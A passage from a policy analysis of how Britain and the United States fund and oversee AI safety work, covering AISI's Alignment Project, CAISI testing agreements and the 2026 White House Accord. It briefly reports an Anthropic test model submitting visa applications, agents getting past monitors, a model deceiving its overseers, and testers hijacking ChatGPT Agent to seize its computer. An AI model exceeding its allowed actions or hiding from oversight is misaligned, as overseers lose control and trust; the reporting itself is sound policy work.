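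A rule requiring companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety would need a definition of safety research, which companies would have a strong incentive to stretch. Suppose a firm with a research budget of $300 million already spends $30 million on safety teams and $70 million on making its models follow instructions, mainly because customers want that. Counting the $70 million would let the firm comply without doing anything new, but excluding all of it would ignore some real alignment research. Computing time is no easier to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the alignment of very advanced AI, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it.

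A levy would avoid part of the problem. Companies would pay a fixed share of revenue, which accountants already measure, into a fund run by someone else. They would no longer choose the research topics, and they might cut their own safety teams to pay the levy, so the additionality calculation applies to a levy too.

Other proposals require particular safety work and make the company pay for it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would make the largest developers publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Representative Pramila Jayapal's much stricter framework would require AI companies worth at least $1bn to get a charter from Congress, and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style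 Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She had not introduced it as a bill by late November. Both proposals would create demand for better tests, which might stimulate more research than a spending quota would.

Emergency law goes further still. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the American president powers over private industry for national defence. Zelikow and colleagues (December 2024) list powers to claim chips, energy and software ahead of other customers and to demand information from companies. They also think the Act lets a president force companies into a research partnership. But the clause they quote lets the president "make provision" for moving new technology from commercial research into defence, which looks more like permission to spend money than to force a laboratory to take part. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes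 that using the Act to take over AI development is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

President Biden used the Act's power to demand information in a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report their plans and safety results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not require any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A gentler, less discussed provision of the Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic.

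More recently, in June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, a software firm sued, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month. The president had also asked developers that month to submit models for voluntary review, and they almost certainly had Anthropic's case in mind when they considered his request.

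A government can order a company to stop a release within a day, but it cannot compel researchers to have good ideas. Zelikow and colleagues note that the best researchers are scarce, come from many countries, and need to believe that their work makes more than one country safer. Many of them could also find another job within a week.

A few proposals would put the state in charge of the research itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for officials to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to do alignment research together. The riskiest training would take place in government data centres cut off from outside networks. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project under direct government control, without endorsing one, and recommends a board with the legal power to halt it and a separate team for each approach to alignment. Separate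 teams would reduce the risk that a central planner bets everything on one idea. Resources are the harder problem. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching the capital, workforce and knowledge of private companies.

### Partnership or regulation?

Most governments prefer the gentler instruments, and critics suspect that they use them to avoid making rules. The critics' favourite example is the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, it commits the companies to less than any of them had publicly demanded and describes controls they already had. The newsletter also points to a line suggesting that the measures might later become law. If they do, the largest companies will have helped to write rules that they already satisfy and that smaller competitors must pay to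 meet. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Kraprayoon's proposal, also published an article in September 2026 warning of a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability.

Defenders of partnership reply that officials cannot write good rules for a technology they have never examined. Zelikow and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, using it to establish international norms and legal safe harbours, and turning it into formal technical standards as the science matures. Courts could use the guidance long before it becomes a formal standard. When a company's product injures somebody, judges often look to expert analysis and industry practice to decide what a careful company would have done, even if neither is binding.

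The Obernolte–Trahan draft lends this reply some support. It would give oversight of the largest developers to CAISSI, the testing centre that now relies on voluntary agreements, and Congress would be unlikely to assign that job to an office that had never tested a model. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the centre would receive $300m over three years, an average of $100m a year, which is about ten times its present budget.

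But the same draft would stop the states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and its federal auditing rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A voluntary programme would thus have helped both to create a federal regulator and to suspend existing state rules.

The order of events matters more than the choice between partnership and regulation. A partnership makes later rules easier to write if it publishes what it learns and its staff can testify to a legislature. If it keeps its findings confidential, the companies and a few officials will know things that lawmakers don't. If ministers then cite the partnership as a reason not to legislate, they prove the critics right. The Trump administration has come close to this. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that it has repeatedly rejected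 calls for sweeping federal legislation in favour of what the president calls "tremendous self-policing".

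## How has the United Kingdom pooled public and company money?

Britain has put public money into its partnerships with AI companies and persuaded the companies to add some of their own. The main example is the Alignment Project, a fund AISI runs for alignment researchers worldwide. Its backers had committed more than £27m by February 2026. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which ministers announced in October 2026, is nominally about eleven times larger, but up to two-thirds of its support will come as the companies' own products and help.

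### Who pays into the Alignment Project

The UK government launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15m. Its announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, set out three kinds of support. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1m. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to £5m in credits for computing time. Private investors would put venture capital into start-ups with alignment products to sell, but they expect a return and will avoid research that nobody can sell.

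Almost seven months later, at the end of an international AI summit in India, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller backers joined, and the total rose by £12m.

| Type of backer | Names | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None |
| Companies | OpenAI, AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft | OpenAI £5.6m, AWS up to £5m in credits |
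| Charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

OpenAI's £5.6m is about a fifth of the £27m. It is unclear whether the £27m includes the AWS credits. If so, OpenAI and AWS supply up to 39 per cent, and fourteen other backers, including AISI itself, supply the remaining £16m or so in unknown proportions. AISI says it has given more than £15m in grants to outside researchers, but it has run other grant programmes too, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fund is public money or how much company money each public pound attracted.

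Anthropic's contribution is especially unclear. The government named only AWS as a supplier of computing time, but Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* both reported that Anthropic would supply some too.

Even at its original £15m (about $20m), the fund was large for its field. Transformer compared it with the roughly $12m that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But ARIA, a British agency that backs high-risk research, was already spending far more on its £59m Safeguarded AI programme.

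### How a project gets a grant

AISI's alignment team wrote the research agenda, which called for work on how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and how to stop systems that do attempt them from carrying them out. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the team said it deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. This is a sensible use of public money if the team is right about which areas are neglected. Seven outside experts, listed on the project's website, advise on the fund's direction.

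Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, including up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. AISI judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI. These sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals, so nobody would judge an application they had helped to write.

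The same guidance allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. This is the weakest point in the design, because a company that joined at the launch could in principle have marked down a project that might embarrass it. It is unclear whether any company scored applications, or how much its scores would have counted.

Funders can also sign separate contracts with the projects they support. AISI uses a standard agreement that grantees cannot negotiate, but other funders may set different terms in their own agreements, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. The Alignment Project therefore seems to work more like a shared application process than a single fund.

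As a result, the rules on publishing results and owning inventions may differ between grantees. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one applicant asked whether papers would need approval, given the number of funders in the background. The question matters because a company whose contract let it delay or block a paper could suppress an unfavourable result, even if it had no say in choosing the project.

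The source of the money also affected how long a project could last. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. The short limit may come from the government's financial year, which ends in March. It is awkward for research because a project that starts within two weeks of a November decision, as AISI planned, has no time to hire anyone, a problem several applicants raised. The team has to use existing staff, who may put other work aside.

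AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, which is easier for a university than for a two-person start-up. But the fund covers all of a project's eligible costs, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, whereas British research councils normally pay 80 per cent.

### The first sixty grants

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, as it reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It therefore funded at most 7.5 per cent of all applications and 59 per cent of those it shortlisted. AISI rejected most applications at the first stage, on the basis of a short form, and its timetable allowed just one week for that stage. The winning projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s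 international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The average grant depends on what the £27m covers. When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it described the sum as the total funding available, and the government and OpenAI described it similarly. But AISI later wrote on the project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that over £27m had been awarded to over 60 projects in the first round. The February description is safer to use, because the government was still promising a second round at the time and would presumably have needed money for it. Still, OpenAI meant its gift for the first round, so most of the money may well have been awarded.

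Dividing £27m by 60 gives £450,000, which is best treated as an upper limit on the average grant. If £5m of the total was computing credits, the average cash grant was at most about £367,000.

AISI described three of the projects in detail. In one, LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue hidden aims. The system also tracks where its information came from and how reliable it is.

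The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI systems. Part of their project concerns "memory design". For example, a human negotiator who learns the other side's lowest price cannot choose to forget it, but a developer could build an AI agent that forgets it. They and their colleagues want to find out whether controlling what agents remember offers new ways to shape their behaviour.

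Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many different settings of the weights can fit the training data, and it is hard to predict which one a standard optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped to develop an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. A developer might then be able to work out which results are likely and make safer ones more likely. The team will test whether this works at a meaningful scale. It will also test a change that could make training faster and models better, so this is one of the safety projects that might also make AI more powerful.

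The grants probably differ in how much extra research they produced. LawZero was already developing Scientist AI and might have done some of the funded work without AISI. The economists are better evidence that the fund is useful, because without a grant they could easily have worked on something else.

The government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, and in March AISI still expected one, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. By August, applications were closed and AISI thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The project has had only one round of funding so far, so researchers who turned to alignment because of it cannot count on a second grant when their first runs out.

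### What OpenAI's money buys

OpenAI has said that its gift would not affect which projects were chosen. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the maximum of £450,000 a project, £5.6m would cover about twelve. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit and another of the new backers, is helping to administer the money.

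OpenAI's claim is fairly credible because the company publicly joined only when AISI announced the winners, so it had little chance to influence which topics AISI advertised or who applied. It could still have preferred some vetted projects to others, and a published list of who funded each grant would settle this. The founding companies, AWS and Anthropic, had more chance to influence the choice because they were involved from the start.

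OpenAI also benefits somewhat from the gift, since its name appears beside those of several governments and it may learn early about useful ideas. Neither benefit is improper, and £5.6m is a reasonable price for twelve projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the Cabinet Office put the lab's total support at up to £300m, and Paul called it a £300m laboratory in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*. Only £100m of that is government money. OpenAI has promised £100m in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100m in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind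 and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also help, but the government has not said how much their contributions are worth.

Much of this work is not AI safety research in the strict sense. Faster vaccine development, for example, is useful against natural viruses as well as those made with AI's help. The lab will also study biological risks that AI creates, but its first tasks are detection and medicines. Counting the £300m as AI safety research would therefore overstate how much Britain spends on it.

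The lab will be an independent non-profit, whereas AISI is part of a ministry. That should let it take philanthropic money and move faster than a government department. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a wider British strategy of building AI institutions outside existing departments. But a lab that has built its methods around two companies' models would still depend on those companies, and would struggle if either withdrew access or changed its terms.

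The government has not yet given details of the scientific advisory committee, whose members are to come from universities, industry and charities. The committee's powers will matter more than they would at an ordinary laboratory, because if the lab found that a supplier's model made it easier to create a pathogen, somebody would have to decide whether to publish the finding. That person should not work for the supplier. The companies and the government already have close links, since Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international work and welcomed the new lab on its behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

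### What a credit is worth

A credit lets its holder use a company's computers or models up to a stated value, normally at the list price. It is worth less than the same amount of cash because it buys only one supplier's products. A biosecurity lab, for example, can't use model credits to pay for the virologists, freezers and safe workspaces it also needs.

Suppose a company gives a lab £100 in credits for its models. If the lab had received £100 in cash, it would have spent £30 on the models and £70 on staff and equipment. The first £30 of credits is worth as much as cash, because the lab would have bought that use anyway. The other £70 pays for extra use that the lab would not have bought at full price. If that extra use is worth half its list price to the lab, the gift is worth £30 plus £35, or £65. If £20 of the credits for extra use expire, the gift is worth £55.

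The cost to the company again depends on whether it has spare machines. If it does, and each pound's worth of use costs 25p to provide, the £100 gift costs it £25. If it has to turn away paying customers, the gift could cost it close to £100 in lost sales.

With these invented proportions, the companies' £200m would be worth £130m to the lab if it used every credit. The true figure could be higher or lower. A lab that runs models day and night might use up its credits quickly and want more. How long the lab has to use them also matters, because £100m of credits would be much harder to use up in two years than in ten.

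The companies' pledges also include "trusted access" to models without some of the usual restrictions on biological questions, which might be worth more than its list price. AI companies block some of these questions for ordinary customers because the answers could help someone make a weapon. Trusted access may not be for sale at all, in which case cash could not replace it. A sensible set of accounts would list public cash, company cash, credits and special access separately, because only the two cash amounts can be added together without dispute.

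AWS's credits for the Alignment Project are probably closer to cash, because many research groups already buy cloud computing and can run whatever software they like on it. AISI also tailors the mix of cash, credits and expert help to each project, so a mathematician who needs only a salary does not have to take computing time.

### AISI's own budget and its agreements with companies

The government allocated £240m to AISI in its June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the autumn 2026 Budget added £120m. If both sums cover the same years, AISI's funding has risen by half. HM Treasury said the extra money was for testing new systems, research and technical standards. It did not mention outside grants, so the increase does not guarantee a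 second round of the Alignment Project.

The increase is also small compared with what the companies spend. CNA noted that Anthropic alone had more than $12bn in operating expenses the previous year, and £120m is about 1.3 per cent of that. AISI could not afford to build the most advanced models itself, so it depends on the companies for access to theirs.

AISI gets this access, and some joint research, through voluntary agreements. When the government announced an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, the company promised to keep working with AISI to research and evaluate what AI systems can do (UK government, 2025). Google DeepMind signed a memorandum on safety research with AISI in December 2025. Joint research can let AISI's staff work on questions that can be answered only with a company's own models, which a grant to a university usually cannot do.

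The agreements have limits. In July 2025, City AM reported that a lack of direct access to model weights and training data had hampered AISI's tests. A company can also stop cooperating at any time, and the American government has since asked companies to let it see new models before AISI does. Access probably gives companies more influence over AISI than money does. OpenAI's £5.6m goes to grantees, and AISI would keep its staff and budget without it, but AISI's testers would lose much of their most useful work if OpenAI withdrew its unreleased models. This gives AISI a reason to avoid quarrels with the companies, though there is no public evidence that it has made AISI gentler with them.

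### How well the fund protects its research

The Alignment Project has some good protections against influence from its funders. AISI published its criteria in advance, kept research sponsors off the panel that judged their applicants, and took advice from people at several universities. No company seems to supply most of the money. The agenda, which includes an economist's research on forgetting, is also probably broader than a company would have chosen.

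Letting each funder score applications undermines these protections, and the separate contracts could too. AISI could fix both problems by asking companies to pay into a common account before applications open and by using one contract for every grant. Some companies might then give less because they could no longer support their favourite topics. Lower contributions would be worth accepting if the fund's main purpose is to support research the companies neglect. The amounts companies gave would also show how much they value independent research.

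The advisers also have overlapping roles. Bengio advises the fund and founded LawZero, which received a grant. Among the other advisers, Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. These overlaps don't show wrongdoing, because the advisers guide the fund's direction while AISI assigns the detailed assessment to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Excluding everyone with a connection would also exclude most of the expertise in a field this small. But when AISI announced LawZero's grant, it did not explain how it had handled Bengio's double role, though it could easily have added a sentence on who had stepped aside.

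It is too early to judge the research. The government announced the awards in February 2026, and projects may run for up to two years, so some will not finish until 2028. The shortest AISI-funded projects should already be over, and each grantee must send AISI a final report. But most of the public evidence so far concerns applications and money. It shows that many researchers want to work on alignment if someone funds them, but not that they have discovered anything.

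AISI could also test fairly cheaply whether the fund supported research that would not have happened otherwise. It could ask the applicants behind the 41 shortlisted projects it turned down whether they went ahead anyway. If most of them found other money, the fund probably added less than its total suggests. If most dropped the idea, the case for another round would be much stronger. The rejected projects were presumably weaker on average, so the best comparison would be between those that just missed a grant and those that only just got one.

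## What has the United States asked of its AI companies, and what has it got?

American agencies have mainly asked AI companies for access to their models, and the companies have given them a good deal. The agencies have asked for far less research, and have paid for little since an early grant programme. Testing and research overlap, because someone has to invent a test before anyone can run it. But testing a finished model mostly yields facts about that model, while research on testing or alignment yields methods that others can use on the next one.

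### Three early arrangements

In 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20m grant programme. Developers often check a model against a fixed set of test cases, which gives little assurance about how it will handle new situations. The NSF wanted methods that would still work in those situations, such as ways to notice odd behaviour while a system is in use or to inspect its internal logic. Anyone who claimed a system was safe had to define "safe" precisely and support the claim with a proof or experiments. The programme was only for research and did not involve government testers.

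The NSF announced $10.9m of awards in autumn 2023 and took a second set of applications in January 2024. There does not appear to have been a third round. NSF grants usually last several years, so some projects may still be running, but their researchers have no obvious successor programme to apply to.

NIST's AI safety consortium, which opened in February 2024, brought companies and universities together to write guidelines. Its members worked on how to measure dangerous abilities, how to attack a model to find its weaknesses, and how to label AI-generated content. Members mainly contributed expertise to this measurement research. The consortium outlasted the Biden administration, though in 2025 NIST removed the term "AI safety" from the members' agreement. Outsiders cannot easily trace any particular finding to the consortium.

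The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements covered safety research as well as testing and evaluation, according to Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*. By the end of the year, the American and British governments had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings.

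A year later, OpenAI described how the testing had made a product safer. The American testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, they could, about half the time, take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. There is much less public information about the research part of the agreements.

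### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration kept the agreements and published its own research priorities in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. One section covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attack, much the same subjects that researchers worried about loss of control would have chosen. It recommended that DARPA lead a technology programme on all three with CAISI and the NSF, and that officials prioritise them in the next national research plan. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems.

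The plan had no budget of its own. CAISI's funding stayed at $10m in fiscal 2026, even though the plan gave it several new jobs. Backers of Britain's Alignment Project committed £27m (roughly $36m), more than three times CAISI's annual budget. DARPA and the NSF have larger budgets and may have paid for relevant work under other headings, but there is no clear public evidence of a new programme on the scale the plan implied.

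An executive order of June 2026 steers some federal grants towards companies that use AI to find software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. These grants should help defend computers against AI-assisted hacking, but they do little to make the AI systems themselves behave as intended.

### The agreements of May 2026

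In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before release and test them again afterwards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, which officials had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, that is about two a month, which is a respectable rate for a small office.

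Companies often gave the evaluators versions of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus, but its safeguards block 97 of the 100. An evaluator would see all 60 correct answers with the safeguards off, but at most three with the public version. Testing only the public version would give good evidence about the safeguards, but almost none about what a user could get by defeating them or what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

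The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can draw on government secrets about past weapons programmes. Specialists from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security. But most of this work is testing, and outside researchers are unlikely to see the methods.

CAISI did some research of its own in the same months. In March it began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on methods for evaluating AI systems without exposing confidential data. If these methods work, a company could let outsiders test a model without handing over the model or seeing the secret test questions. The centre also asked for comments on draft advice about automated testing and started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

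CAISI soon took down the May announcement on instructions from White House officials, who were still finishing the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There is no indication that the companies had asked for this or that the agreements ended.

### Early access under the June order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains the process. The Treasury and the departments of defence and homeland security had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can submit a model for a classified test of its hacking abilities. If the model crosses a threshold set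 by the National Security Agency (NSA), it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials also help the developer choose those partners.

The 30-day review period was a compromise. Tom's Hardware reports that a previous draft set 90 days and that an early unsigned draft would have made the process mandatory. The final text, quoted in Gungor's *Trump issues executive order for 30-day voluntary review of advanced AI* (2026), rules out reading it as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing". An official has since said that the administration has finalised the scheme, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

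A developer has some reason to refuse, because if two competitors finish similar models on the same day and only one submits its model, that one could reach its first customers a month later than the other. But TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The export controls on Anthropic that month gave developers another reason to be cautious about refusing.

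Officials can also use their right to help choose trusted partners to reward and punish companies, and the order sets no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use this power against companies it was in dispute with. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* recounts that the company had resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and that the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk". The label stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it.

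The order is narrower in scope than the May agreements. Its benchmark concerns hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but skilled at deceiving its overseers could fall outside it. But the order gives the government a say in who uses the model next, which the May agreements did not do. Neither obliges a company to delay a release because of a bad result, and the order contains no research programme on alignment.

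In September 2026 American officials reportedly asked companies to let US testers see new models before AISI does. Few details are public, but the effect on AISI would depend on timing. If a company finishes a model 45 days before a fixed launch date and the American testers have it to themselves for the first 30, AISI gets 15. The two governments' testers worked side by side in 2024, but under this request they would no longer start together. American officials could reasonably argue that they should be the first to learn what American companies have built. However, the public would learn less, because AISI still publishes some of its findings and CAISSI does not.

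### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the wording. The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four "layers of controls and audits" and ends with two clauses about the future.

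| Clause | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Which findings should delay a release |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and fix problems | The team's size and powers |
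| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess the same controls | Who qualifies, which methods they use and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What happens if the directors and managers disagree |
| Joint standards | To meet the other signatories regularly and agree on good practice | Who else attends |
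| Future law | Nothing definite, only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law | When, and which steps |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Each company will therefore choose and pay the auditor that judges it. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow detailed public standards and can lose their licences. AI auditing has little of this, though Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

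The accord has a close predecessor. The Biden administration had collected voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies by September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

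The 2026 accord is better on this point because it gives a named group of directors responsibility for fixing problems. It is weaker on research. The 2023 signatories also promised to prioritize research on AI's risks to society and to share information about managing risks with governments and academics. The 2026 signatories promised no research spending and no sharing beyond their own meetings. The regular meetings could lead to joint work on testing methods, but they carry some legal risk. Crowell & Moring notes that private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

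Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and they had no deadlines for two months. On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

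These dates make the accord easier to check, but a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the standards it is supposed to be audited against. The board committee might then meet on the day the standards take effect, with almost no evidence to review. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt different ones. A first review in January will show whether the committees exist, but learning whether they find anything will take at least another round.

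### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

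The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to finish its work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists the three committees the Force set up. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a separate working group on the accord. Ferguson's position is a little awkward, because his agency enforces antitrust law while the Force oversees an agreement that encourages competitors to meet.

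The closest the Force comes to research is a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last is close to alignment. Like the AI Action Plan, the report could identify gaps for an agency to fund, but someone would still have to find the money.

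Michael's committee, which may matter more in the short run, is to design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

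It's unclear what would happen to a company that ignored this warning. The White House said the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, but those agencies enforce existing law, which may not prohibit late reporting. MeriTalk reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody yet knew what authority the role carried or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models.

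Incident reports could also help researchers. Someone who builds monitors for AI agents would learn a lot from a detailed record of how an agent got past one. The White House has promised that the Force will consult consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and others, but it has not promised to share the reports with outside researchers.

### Who controls CAISSI?

While the White House was creating new bodies, it also tightened its control over an existing one, CAISI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a former Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI, and the White House made him resign within days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The researcher's successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

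The centre stopped publishing reports on models in June, after Cairncross and other officials told it to halt them while they put the executive order into effect. It kept testing models internally. A national security memo issued that month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre. Hindustan Times describes a dispute inside the administration, in which some officials thought Cairncross was giving a new group work that the centre already did. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power.

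The pause was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, but it outlasted the 60 days the order allowed for designing the scheme. Congress started asking about it in August. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News found that the centre still wasn't publishing. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

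CNA had similarly reported in October that, about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him, and that the three officials due to move to the White House would report to those two men. A White House official blamed the change on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. If CNA's account is right, the change began before the June order and was partly Lutnick's own idea, which makes it less likely that the White House simply took over the centre.

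There is a reasonable case for the move. An office with $10m and no permanent director has little influence in Washington, and its findings are more likely to affect decisions if decision-makers receive them directly. Some observers told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Security officials also have good reasons to withhold some results, since announcing that a new model can break into a widely used system before anyone has fixed the flaw would help attackers.

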